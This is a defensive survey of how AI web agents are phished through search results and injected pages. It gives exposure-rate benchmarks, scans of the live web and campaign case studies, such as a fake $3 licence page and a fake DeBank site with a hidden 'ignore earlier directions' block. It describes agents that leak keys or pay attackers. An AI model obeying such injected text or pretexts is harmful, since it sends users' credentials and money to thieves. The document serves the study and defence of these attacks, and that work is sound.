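# Phishing and social engineering of AI agents through web search results: attacks and screening

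## How an AI agent searches the web and where an attacker can intervene

A web agent is a program in which a language model reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing, downloading files or calling other software, known as tools. A search agent sends queries to a search service and uses the pages it returns to answer a question or continue a task. Many commercial assistants do both. People use them to compare products, book travel or repair software, all of which require the agent to read text written by strangers.

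Some of that text is written to steal from the user. Phishing means posing as a trusted party to obtain credentials, money or personal data. A credential is anything that proves identity or grants access, such as a password, a session token, a one-time code, a private key, or an API key, which lets one program use another's service. Social engineering is the wider practice of using a plausible pretext, rather than a technical exploit, to get a target to act against its own or its user's interest. Both practices were first used on people, but they also work on agents. An agent has a further weakness because it may mistake a sentence on a web page for an instruction from its user.

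### The search-and-read loop

A task starts with the user's request and, usually, standing instructions from the agent's developer. An outsider has little influence over this step unless the user pastes a stranger's email or bug report into the request.

The model then decides whether to search, and writes a query. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, searches when a request depends on recent or changing facts, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*. A single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. Attackers do not write these queries, but they can guess many of them, because thousands of people run into the same error message or want the same support number. An attacker can publish a page that repeats the exact wording and wait for an agent to search for it.

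The search service returns a list of results. In Anthropic's version, each entry contains an address, a title, the date of the last update and content from the page. An outsider writes the title and text and chooses the address, which may be a lookalike domain that resembles a genuine address. Outsiders can also influence the order of the list through search poisoning, or SEO poisoning (after "search engine optimisation"), which means making a malicious page rank high for chosen queries. The agent's developer can do little about this because, as Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFESEARCH*, proprietary algorithms rank the open web, whereas a company that searches its own document collection can audit and repair it.

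The agent then chooses which pages to open. According to Anthropic's page *Web fetch tool*, Claude picks the "most promising" results and retrieves them in full. The amount of information available for this choice varies by product. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept only the title and address of each result, so it had to choose using only text that the site's owner had written. Anthropic's basic search tool instead loads every result into the model's input, so a malicious page can reach the model without anyone choosing to open it. Newer versions let the model write code that filters the results first, which Anthropic presents as a way to reduce processing.

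A downloaded page is converted before it reaches the model. Anthropic's fetch tool takes the full text of a page and extracts the text of PDFs, but it does not support pages that build their content with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser. According to *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents that operate a browser work from the page's HTML code, its accessibility tree (an outline that browsers prepare for screen readers), a screenshot, or some mixture of these.

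The outsider controls all of this material, including parts that no human visitor would notice. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, lists text of zero size, text hidden by the page's styling, and text inside HTML attributes. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells defences against such attacks. The server can also send different visitors different pages, a practice called cloaking, so a site can show people a harmless page and give agents another. Zychlinski (2025) observes in *A Whole New World* that agents are easy to recognise because automation software leaves traces and some companies publish their agents' identifiers.

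The converted text joins the conversation. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behaviour, the application appends a tool's response as a new message and calls the model again, and so on until the model ends its turn. Each round yields an answer or another tool call, which may be a further search, a click, a command or a payment. Guo and colleagues write the loop as a formula:

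*a*ₜ = Π(*s*ₜ, *T*, *B*, *H*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, Π the agent with its model, *s*ₜ the page as the agent observes it, *T* the user's task, *B* background information about the user, and *H*ₜ the history of earlier pages and actions. The attacker supplies only *s*ₜ, but that page becomes part of the history at the next step, so text from early in a task can affect an action much later. The same function also takes *B* as input, which may include the user's personal details.

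### Orders and strangers' text in one stream

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. For example, a database can treat whatever a visitor types into a form purely as data. SQL injection, once a common attack on websites, has become rare since developers adopted the technique that enforces this. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent way to separate the two. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and that text combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page in a single sequence.

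Model developers use special markers to show where the user's message and a tool's output begin in that sequence, and they train the model to rank these sources. OpenAI ranks its own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's. Tool output and quoted text have "No Authority", so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates authority to them. But the model only learns to follow this ranking through training, and its architecture does not enforce it.

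Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to measure how well the habit holds. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical text inside different markers, so that the probes could learn only the markers' effect. On injected text, the probes' readings matched the role that the text imitated, whatever its markers. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the attack success rate (the share of test runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) rose from 2% where the probes showed the least role confusion to 70% where they showed the most.

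The labels still have some effect. In another test by Ye and colleagues, on models from 2025, a plain hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. They attribute this resistance to memorization of familiar attacks, which would give little protection against new wording. They cite work in which human testers almost always defeated models with near-perfect benchmark scores. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. David C expects that designers can reduce this risk but may never eliminate it.

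### What makes an agent worth attacking

The harm a confused model can do depends on what it can reach. Course slides from UT Austin list what a coding agent typically has: a shell (a command line that runs any program), the user's files, the network, accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub, and cloud services. Keys for those services are often stored in plain files in the project folder. An agent in a browser may have the user's logged-in sessions, stored passwords, and a payment tool. In a logged-in session, a bank or mail provider cannot tell the agent's clicks from the customer's. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had those tools directly.

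Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) attributes the danger to the combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending data out. An attacker can exploit an agent with all three to send private data to a place the attacker controls, which is called exfiltration. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea but widens the third element to any ability to change something or communicate externally, which includes making payments and deleting files. Meta advises that an agent have at most two of the three properties in one session unless a human supervises it. An agent that searches the open web is already exposed to untrusted content, so under this rule it has to give up one of the other two. In Meta's examples, a travel assistant asks a person to confirm each booking, and a research agent browses freely in a browser with no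 logged-in sessions. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Web search*, similarly recommends running public searches and lookups in private records as separate requests.

An agent with no access of its own can still harm users through its answers. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page in its search results. The code exposed the developer's private key, and the developer lost about $2,500. ChatGPT had only answered a question, and the developer used the code with their own access. Meta also warns that its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answer.

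### Orders and pretexts

Indirect prompt injection is one of two ways an attacker can use a web page to make an agent act. The attacker places instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model treats them as orders although its user never gave them. David C's example is a CV with hidden text instructing a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. The attack is called indirect because the attacker never touches the system and only writes something that it will later process, perhaps during a routine summary or translation.

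A web page can socially engineer an agent without giving the model instructions, by making a harmful step look like part of the task. Guo and colleagues copied ordinary web pages and added a popup that said login was required to continue. The popup itself did not request any private data. An agent that accepted this requirement clicked through to a login page the attackers controlled and entered what it knew about its user.

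The literature does not use these terms consistently. Guo and colleagues class their own attack as indirect prompt injection, while OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* draws a similar distinction between hidden instructions, which target an agent's perception, and authoritative or emotional content, which targets its reasoning. A defender can test which kind of attack a page uses by deleting every sentence that addresses an AI and checking what is left. If the rest of the page is harmless, the attack was an injection. If a false login form or a dangerous command remains, the page relies on a pretext, and a filter that searches for instructions to the model will miss it.

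Many attacks mix the two. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and reproduces a 2025 email as an example. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring and lists plausible chores, but it also states that the reader's assistant is fully authorized to submit an employee's details to an outside system. The attack worked half the time in tests with one user request.

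### Five stages and three places to screen

An attack by any route has to get through five stages. A screening model is a model or classifier that inspects an address, a page or a planned action and decides whether the agent may proceed. It can act at three points during these stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | What a screen can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Be found | The page appears in the results for a query that the agent sends | The address |
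| Be read | The page's text reaches the model, in a search result or a download | The address, then the page text |
| Be believed | The model takes the text for an order from its user, or for a true account of what the task requires | The page text |
| Cause an action | The model issues a tool call that serves the attacker | The planned action |
| Collect the proceeds | Data, money or control reaches the attacker | The planned action, above all its destination |

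The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage in the table: being found, being read once found, and so on. Experiments usually skip the early stages. Dong and colleagues insert one bad site into genuine search results, and Guo and colleagues have the agent visit the copied page as part of its task. The average success rate of 86% in *LoginTrap* therefore applies to agents that had already reached the page, and doesn't measure how often a real search would have led them there.

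An invented example shows how such an attack could work. A developer's build fails with an error from a software package called quillparse, and the developer tells a coding agent to fix it. The agent searches for the exact error message. One result has the error in its title and an address that differs from that of the package's real documentation site by a hyphen, so the agent downloads the page. The page explains the error correctly, then says the current version works only after the developer verifies the installation with a registry key (the credential for publishing new versions of the package), and gives a command to do so. Legitimate packages have similar setup steps. The agent reads the key from a file in the project folder and runs the command, which sends the key to the attacker. Because the page's explanation was correct, the build now works, and the agent reports success. The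 attacker can now use the key to publish a malicious version of quillparse.

Zychlinski ran a similar test on an internal website. Human visitors saw ordinary programming documentation, while agents saw a demand to authenticate with a secret key from the user's machine. The coding tool Cursor disclosed the key whether it used Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test was small, and newer models have replaced all three. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* include an example of the injection route, a 2025 demonstration by PromptArmor in which tiny text in an integration guide led Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect credentials and send them out.

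A screen that runs before a page is downloaded can check its address, and in the quillparse case the stray hyphen might be enough to flag it. Developers can also limit which domains an agent searches. OpenAI's search tool accepts a list of up to 100 permitted or 100 blocked domains. Address checks work poorly when a reputable site hosts material from strangers, as GitHub did in the case of the $2,500 loss.

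Once the page has arrived, a screen can examine the text before the main model reads it. The screen needs the same copy that the agent received, since a checking service that fetches the page separately may get the harmless version. Hidden instructions are easier to detect at this point than text like that on the quillparse page, which has no hidden instructions and contains only sentences that could appear in honest documentation. OpenAI compares judging such text to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

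Just before the tool call runs, the wording of the page matters much less, because a screen can check the action itself, such as a command that would send a registry key to a host unconnected with the registry. Fixed rules also help here. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, and Willison explains why this blocks a common trick, in which injected text tells the model to put private data into a new web address and then visit it. But the rule applies only to that tool, and an agent with a shell has other ways to send data. Anthropic warns that some risk of exfiltration remains.

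All three kinds of screening can raise false alarms. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a screening model wrongly flags. Even a low rate matters because agents read many pages. If an agent reads 30 harmless pages during a research task, and the screen has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one needless interruption is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

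## Measurements of how often searches return malicious pages

To measure how often real searches return malicious pages, without planting any themselves, researchers need queries like those agents send and a reliable way to decide which results are malicious. Published figures range from under 1% to 47%, mainly because the studies measured different things.

### Ordinary coding searches

The closest thing to a base rate comes from the WebSec Benchmark, which AIR Research Lab published on 23 November 2026. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lab sent 4,719 ordinary coding queries about debugging errors, installing packages and choosing libraries to eight search APIs, which are search services that other software can query directly. The eight were Firecrawl, Tavily, Perplexity, Parallel, Exa, Nimble, Brave and You.com.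 They returned more than 282,000 results, and every service returned known-malicious content at least once. Depending on the service, 0.8% to 2.2% of searches returned such content.

If every query went to every service, the laboratory ran 37,752 searches. Known-malicious content appeared in 534 of them, or 1.4%, which is within the range for the individual services. The headline figure of 1,026 exposures also includes "risky" content, which Faisal does not define, so 534 is the safer number to use.

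The queries are realistic but do not come from live use. The team started with 8,684 recorded sessions in which open-source coding agents fixed real GitHub issues, picked the 850 with the most searching, and wrote 50 plausible searches for each. That would make 42,500 queries, but Faisal does not explain how the team got from there to 4,719. Choosing search-heavy sessions may have biased the sample towards difficult or obscure problems. Few good pages exist for an obscure error message, so a malicious page has less competition in the search results.

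A bigger weakness is that Faisal does not say how the laboratory assigned the label "known malicious". AIR has also not yet released its scanner or queries, so outsiders cannot check the count. The label suggests a match against lists of reported addresses or files. Such lists miss new pages, which would make the published rate too low, but they can also flag a whole domain for one bad file, which would make it too high. The laboratory fetched each result page twice, once as an AI agent and once as a browser, so it could have caught cloaked pages that a single visit would miss.

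AIR Research Lab also has a commercial interest in finding a high exposure rate, which would help sell its parent company's product. The parent, AIR Security, launched publicly in September with $50 million in funding. Its launch announcement (AIR, 2026) describes the product as an "inline firewall" that protects agents from malicious instructions and untrusted data. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, reports that the firewall also checks plugins and MCP servers (programs that connect agents to outside tools and data) for hidden instructions and excessive permissions. The lab's count may still be right, but it needs replication. Faisal reports that independent researchers have begun testing the same idea with a public method.

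The benchmark also ranks the services on an index in which a higher score means safer results. Firecrawl came first with 21.59 and You.com last with 5.02. The top score is about four times the bottom one, whereas the highest exposure rate is less than three times the lowest, so the index is not simply the inverse of the exposure rate. Without the index's formula, a developer choosing a service will find the exposure rates more useful. Switching from the service with the worst rate to the one with the best would cut exposed searches from about 104 to about 38 in 4,719, a worthwhile reduction that still leaves many for a screening model to catch.

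### Searches built around malicious sites

In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) started with malicious sites and tested whether AI search engines would cite them. These engines retrieve pages and use a language model to write an answer from those pages.

The team collected 24,037 reported addresses from three threat databases: 17,225 from PhishTank, 4,385 from LevelBlue and 2,427 from ThreatBook. They kept only sites that still responded, had a valid security certificate and allowed crawlers to read them, and dropped link shorteners, cloud storage and domain marketplaces. This left 791 sites. GPT-4o produced five keywords for each site from its title, headings and metadata. The team removed sites with uninformative keywords and checked the rest by hand, using detection services for unclear cases. Three people cross-checked the labels. The test set is a random sample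 of 100 of the 325 sites that passed.

This labelling is far better documented than AIR's, but the team removed sites where hackers had added a malicious page to an otherwise harmless domain, which are the pages an address check is most likely to miss. The team also defined harmful content broadly, including piracy, gambling and adult material as well as phishing and malware.

The team tested ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot, TextCortex, Grok, Doubao and Kimi. Across the seven, 47% of responses were risky, and 34% cited the harmful content directly in the answer. Questions in natural language carried less risk than lists of keywords, and queries consisting of the site's address carried more, so asking one of these engines about a suspicious link was a poor way to check it.

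The study measured how well the engines filtered out a malicious page once a query matched it, and in late 2024 they often failed to. Each query described a malicious site in terms taken from the site itself, which is close to asking for it by name, so the 47% figure does not show how often ordinary searches return malicious pages. Several of the engines ran on models, such as GPT-4o, that newer ones have since replaced.

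Luo and colleagues also built a filter that combines a GPT-4o tool for rewriting risky content with a classifier for judging web addresses. It dealt with about 83% of the high-risk responses. In an early version of the paper, they reported that the filter labelled 34.42% of harmless addresses as malicious. In the published version, they reported that it reduced the available information by about 10.7%.

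### Wrong login addresses

An agent can also reach a bad site because the model supplies the wrong address. The security firm Netcraft tested this in 2025 by asking a model, in everyday language, where to log in to 50 well-known brands. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the answers contained 131 hostnames (the part of a web address that identifies the site), 34% of which the brands did not control. Nearly 30% of the hostnames were unregistered, parked or otherwise inactive, and another 5% belonged to unrelated businesses. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say*.

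Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Models Mislead Users on Login URLs* specifies that the 131 hostnames in this result were unique, so the numbers do not quite support the common claim that one login answer in three is wrong. If a model gives a bank's correct address nine times and an invented one once, only a tenth of its answers are wrong, but half of its unique hostnames are. Correct answers tend to repeat and invented ones to vary, so the share of wrong answers was probably below a third. Smaller brands fared worse, which Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbots Frequently Get Login URLs Wrong, Netcraft Warns* attributes to their limited presence in training data.

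Most of the wrong hostnames were also harmless on the day of the test because nobody was using them. But an attacker could learn which addresses a model tends to invent, register one and wait for visitors. Unit 42 describes how this could affect software development, where agents send requests to addresses the model has generated. If a coding assistant invents an address for receiving build notifications and an attacker has already registered it, the attacker receives whatever the build system sends, possibly including secrets.

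These invented addresses probably came from the model's memory, because a search engine can't index a page at an unregistered domain. A search tool should therefore reduce this problem, but it can also return malicious pages. SC Media reports that when Netcraft asked Perplexity, which searches the web, for the Wells Fargo login page, the first source it offered was a phishing link. This is a single case, so it can't be used to estimate how often searches return such links.

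### From one search to a whole task

Of these studies, only the WebSec Benchmark gives a rate per ordinary search. An agent on a long task runs many searches, so the chance of meeting at least one malicious result is higher for the task than for any single search. If each search has the same chance *p* of returning known-malicious content, and the searches are independent, the chance of at least one exposure in *n* searches is

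*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Exposure rate per search | At least one exposure in 20 searches | At least one exposure in 50 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (lowest service) | 15% | 33% |
| 1.4% (all eight services together) | 25% | 51% |
| 2.2% (highest service) | 36% | 67% |

A thorough comparison could plausibly take twenty searches, since Anthropic says comparisons can take ten or more. A long research or debugging job could take fifty.

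The figures in the table are probably too high for a typical task, because searches within a task are not independent. An agent stuck on an error rephrases the same question and gets the same pages back. If 50 searches consist of ten distinct questions, each asked five times with identical results, and 1.4% of searches return a malicious page, the chance of encountering at least one falls from 51% to 13%.

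The risk also varies between subjects, since attackers choose which queries to target. Faisal describes a malicious page built to rank first in searches about cryptocurrency projects, which an agent fixing a date-formatting bug would never see. As an extreme example, suppose one task in ten has an exposure rate of 14% per search and the other nine have none. The average is still 1.4%, but only about 10% of 50-search tasks would include a malicious result. Nearly every task in the targeted subject would include one, and usually several.

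The average is 0.7 exposed searches per 50 in all these cases, because it does not depend on whether the exposures are independent of one another. A company that runs 1,000 such tasks should expect about 700 exposed searches, whether they are spread across many projects or concentrated in a few. But if a few subjects account for most of the exposures, stricter checks on those subjects would catch more and interrupt less than the same checks everywhere. AIR's data could be used to test this, since they show which queries returned the 534 bad result lists.

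### Exposure and harm

A malicious page can appear in search results without causing harm, because the agent may never read it or may refuse to follow its instructions.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) studies systems that search the web and write long reports. It measures "return exposure", the share of runs in which the system retrieves an altered page, separately from "target mention", the share of reports that name whatever the attacker was promoting. In three open-source systems, user-generated content, which outsiders can post on someone else's site, made up 16.7%, 18.7% and 23.4% of the retrieved addresses. Nearly all of that material may be harmless, but it gives attackers far more places to post malicious content than a 1.4% rate of known-malicious results would suggest.

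Agents can encounter injected text much more often than they fail because of it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) covers 33,814 test runs in which researchers planted an injection somewhere the agent might come across it. The injected text reached the agent in 53.4% of runs. The agent failed in the way the researchers were testing for in 20.4% of those runs, compared with 0.2% of the runs in which the text never reached it. Overall, the agent failed in about 11% of runs. Among eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, the failure rate after reading the text ranged from 16% to 33%.

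Taking 20% of WebSec's 1.4%, or about three searches in 1,000, gives a poor estimate of how often searches end in harm, because the two figures cover different threats. The planted text behind the 20% figure was an injection aimed at the agent, whereas WebSec's malicious results also include fake package pages, which may contain no instructions to a model and depend on someone installing the package. An agent that only summarises such a page is not harmed, but its user may follow the link. The WebSec team also sent its queries straight to the search services, so its results don't show what an agent would have done next. Measuring harm directly would mean running live agents through ordinary searches with decoy credentials and recording what they sent out or installed.

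## Attack pages found on the live web

Several teams have searched the public web for text written to steer AI agents. They found thousands of pages, most of which contained jokes, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI crawlers away. A smaller number contained requests for money or credentials, including pages on at least ten related scam sites. No team identified an agent that had lost its user's money or credentials to such a page.

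### Scans of the public web

Google published the largest of these scans in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Software first found pages containing well-known injection phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Phrase matching alone was not enough, because most matches came from articles and papers that explain prompt injection. Google's Gemini model therefore judged the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged with the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

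Google sorted the genuine injections into six groups. Some were pranks, such as an invisible request that AI assistants change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, while others wanted assistants to recommend their business. A fourth group was meant to keep AI agents out, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Only the last two groups, which were meant to steal data or destroy files, were plainly malicious. The theft attempts were few and crude, and Google's published example was a website author's experiment. Google saw little use of the more advanced exfiltration prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

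Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. This is the best available evidence that attempts are growing, but Google gives no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for that. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or do not allow crawlers, so the scan excluded most social media, which Google is leaving for a separate study.

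*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, an academic paper by Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the counts that Google left out. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases. Of 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 as injections, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. This rate is far below the 1.4% of coding searches that returned malicious content in the WebSec Benchmark, but the two aren't directly comparable because a crawl counts every page equally, while attackers try to rank high in searches. Many malicious search results also contain no injection.

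Site operators wrote 80.6% of the confirmed injections themselves. Another 17.6% came from material that outsiders had placed on a platform, such as job adverts, and only 1.8% came from user comments. The work on deep-research agents showed that attackers who want to exploit a site's reputation have many places to post, but few seem to have put injections in comments by late 2025. The proportions might be different on social media.

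After adding results from Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected servers, Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 injections, 95% of them copied from 54 templates. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Others are requests for a story or an editorial on some topic. None of the ten most common is a request for a credential or a payment, although two are attempts to influence recommendations. One, on 540 pages of a single site, is a claim that the page is the authoritative source on its subject and that the model should trust no other. The other is an instruction to send the model's user to a different site.

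Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such text works by having 13 models summarise pages containing injections, in 5,200 trials across four page formats. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, perhaps because the model could see that the text came from a comment or a hidden field. The researchers caution, according to trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), that the low figures for raw server responses do not show that raw responses are safer. The test also used the crude injections that people had actually published. Open-weight models failed more often in the experiments with planted injections described earlier.

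Both scans started from known phrases, so their counts of injections are minimums. They could not detect pages that rely on a pretext alone, such as the invented quillparse page, which would not match any of the 3,963 phrases.

### Attacks in security companies' data

Unit 42's March 2026 study used telemetry, the data that a security company's products and sensors report back. It counted 22 techniques for building an injection and classified the pages by aim. The most common aims were making the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting harmful content past an AI moderator (9.5%). Unit 42 does not publish the totals behind these percentages. It also grades severity by the attacker's intent, so a bare request to "delete your database" counts as critical even if no agent would obey it.

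Unit 42 classified 85.2% of the injections as using social engineering. It applies the term to the wording of an instruction, such as an order presented as a security update or a compliance test. Most of these pages therefore still contained an order to the model, so the figure is not the share that relied on a pretext such as a false login form.

The most elaborate page in the study advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount. Its author included 24 separate injections, hoping that one would get an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. Labels left in the source code identified the method behind individual attempts. About three quarters of the pages in the study had only one injection. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this attack working on a deployed ad reviewer.

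The security firm Forcepoint published ten examples in April 2026 in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One page had a hidden comment with a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps for sending it. Another had metadata directing agents to a donation link. A third contained a request for an API key, and a fourth contained a command to delete what appears to be a backup folder.

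Sewani considers the PayPal text ready to use in an attack because it specifies every step. It could also be a prank, since a real thief would have good reason to request less than $5,000. The request for an API key includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the term in hacking competitions for the secret players have to find, so that page may well be a puzzle. Other examples are requests for a poem about corn or repeated use of the word "cows". One is labeled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as cover in case someone inspects the code, though the simpler explanation is that its author was joking.

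The company reports also overlap. Unit 42 had already listed the $5,000 page in March, so adding up cases across reports would count some sites twice. Sewani argues that shared wording across sites suggests organised tooling, but the academic scan found that people also copy harmless templates, such as the request for random numbers, which appeared on 373 hosts. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

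### Hidden text and structured metadata

A page's author can put text for an agent in several places where people are unlikely to notice it. Text in any one place reaches only some agents, because products convert pages differently before the model reads them.

| Where the text is | Why people miss it | Which agents can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visible text, often in a footer | Few visitors read that part of the page | Nearly all, including those that use screenshots |
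| Text hidden by styling | It has no size, matches the background or lies outside the visible area | Agents that read the page's text or code |
| Comments and attributes in the HTML | Browsers do not display them | Agents that read the page's code |
| Structured metadata | It describes the page to search engines and other software | Agents whose tools keep the metadata |
| Text that a script adds after loading | It may appear late and off-screen | Agents that operate a browser |
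| HTTP headers, the technical fields a server sends before a page | Browsers do not show them on the page | Agents whose tools pass on the whole server response |

The share of injections found in each part of a page depends heavily on the sample. Unit 42 found 37.8% in visible text, about 19% in HTML attributes and 16.9% in elements hidden by the page's styling. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% in parts of the server's response that a browser does not display. A filter that deletes hidden text would miss more than a third of the injections in Unit 42's data.

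Headers account for much of the difference. They held 51.2% of the academic team's injections, according to trackr.live, but the team counted every match in a header as genuine without the manual review it gave to other matches. A later scan by Signals Corps covered 217 million server responses from a 2026 snapshot. ilsoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* reports that nearly 8,000 sites sent headers explicitly addressed to AI systems. One header contained a request to reply "meow". Another, from a research project that sets traps for agents, contained text urging them to run a command that downloads a legitimate security tool. Running that command would have done no harm, but an attacker could use the same method to deliver malware.

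Hidden text is common on legitimate pages too. Web developers place text off-screen so that screen readers can read it aloud to blind visitors, and popular design toolkits include a ready-made style for this. Sewani recommends checking both whether the author hid the text and whether it commands an AI or merely quotes a command as an example. A cruder filter would misclassify Unit 42's article, which opens by telling AI agents to treat the attacks it describes as educational and not to follow them.

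Attackers used both JSON-LD and hidden text in two campaigns that Zscaler reported in July 2026. JSON-LD is a common format for structured metadata, which software is supposed to rely on. A site's owner uses it to state what the page is about, who published it and what a product costs. Search engines use these statements to interpret the page, but the owner can write anything in them. Some agents may give such fields more weight than ordinary text, although this varies between products, according to Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

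### The $3 licence

The first campaign used a website posing as documentation for a Python package called requests-secure-v2. The name resembles requests, a popular package for fetching web pages. The attacker packed the site's code with search terms about installing packages and fixing errors, and Zscaler shows the site at the top of the results for the fake package's name. Ranking first for an invented name is easy because no legitimate page competes for it. The attacker also had a GitHub repository with the same name, which could lead a developer or an agent to search for the package.

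The page's metadata listed the package as a software application and a $3 developer licence as the fix for an error about a missing licence key. It also included a link for paying by card. Off-screen text repeated the instruction, so an agent could receive it even if its tools discarded the metadata. The site also had code for sending about 0.0012 ETH, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet. After payment, the page generated and displayed a fake key.

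The attacker also targeted human developers, showing them the same payment options on the visible page. Without its instructions to AIs, the page would still be a fraudulent shop, so this attack combines an injection with a pretext. Paying for an API key is normal in software work, so a screening model would have to notice that nobody connected with the real requests package sells this licence, or that the key comes from code on the page, not from a real service.

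In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that attackers keep payments between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' usual spending limits. If so, capping the size of each payment would offer little protection, but requiring a person to approve every new recipient would stop the purchase.

Zscaler found ten repositories on the attacker's GitHub account, each linked to a similar website. The lures included tools for restaurant bookings, visa applications and downloading images. One of the sites was a running blog that Unit 42 had reported in March, which used off-screen text to press agents to buy a $45 pair of shoes. Two companies found the same operation months apart, which is stronger evidence of a sustained effort to take money from agents than any single page in the earlier scans.

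The attacker's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested. Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier scams. The payments are therefore not evidence that an agent paid for the licence.

### The false DeBank site

The second campaign copied DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The real site is debank.com, and the attacker registered the same name under ".auction". The page's title and metadata contained search phrases such as "DeBank Login", and its JSON-LD listed the real debank.com as the publisher.

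A hidden block near the bottom contained instructions for models to ignore their earlier directions, treat the fake site as the "verified, authoritative destination" for DeBank, rank it first for several searches, including "Is DeBank safe?", and avoid the word "Auction". An agent that complied would send its user to the fake site, or store the false claim where it could mislead the agent in a later task.

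Some warning signs do not require judging the prose. For example, the publisher domain in the metadata does not match the page's domain. Honest sites sometimes have mismatches too, such as when they republish an article, but few offer a login page for a financial service under another company's name.

### The test on 26 models

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it with 26 models in an isolated environment with no real money and no spending limit. In the first test, the agent's instructions described it as an independent assistant for coding problems. Four models paid for the licence: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

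Zscaler removed the payment tools for the DeBank test and asked the agent to identify which addresses were trustworthy. The results depended on what else the model could see:

| What the model received | Models that judged the fake site legitimate |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the genuine DeBank site | None |
| The fake site and other sources, without the genuine site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

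A reference to the genuine site protected every model in this test. An agent could likewise look up a company's official address before judging a page that claims to represent the company. But it would need a reliable source for that address, because the attacker designed the fake site to rank for those searches.

The test probably made the DeBank site easier to recognise than in normal use. Zscaler asked directly which sites were trustworthy, whereas a user would be more likely to ask the agent to open DeBank and check a balance. Like most such experiments, both tests also gave the models the attack page directly instead of having them search for it.

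Zscaler does not report how many times it ran each model. If it ran each one once, a model that pays in one run out of five would have had an 80% chance of appearing safe. The 22 models that did not pay may therefore not be immune. The payment test also cannot show whether the metadata or the hidden text led the other four to pay, because the page contained both.

### Chatbots that sent people to malicious sites

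Attackers can also benefit from an AI system that only recommends a link. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign in May that imitated the download sites of free computer utilities, including CrystalDiskInfo, HWMonitor and PDFgear. The attackers used search poisoning to draw visitors. Microsoft had identified more than 150 related domains since March.

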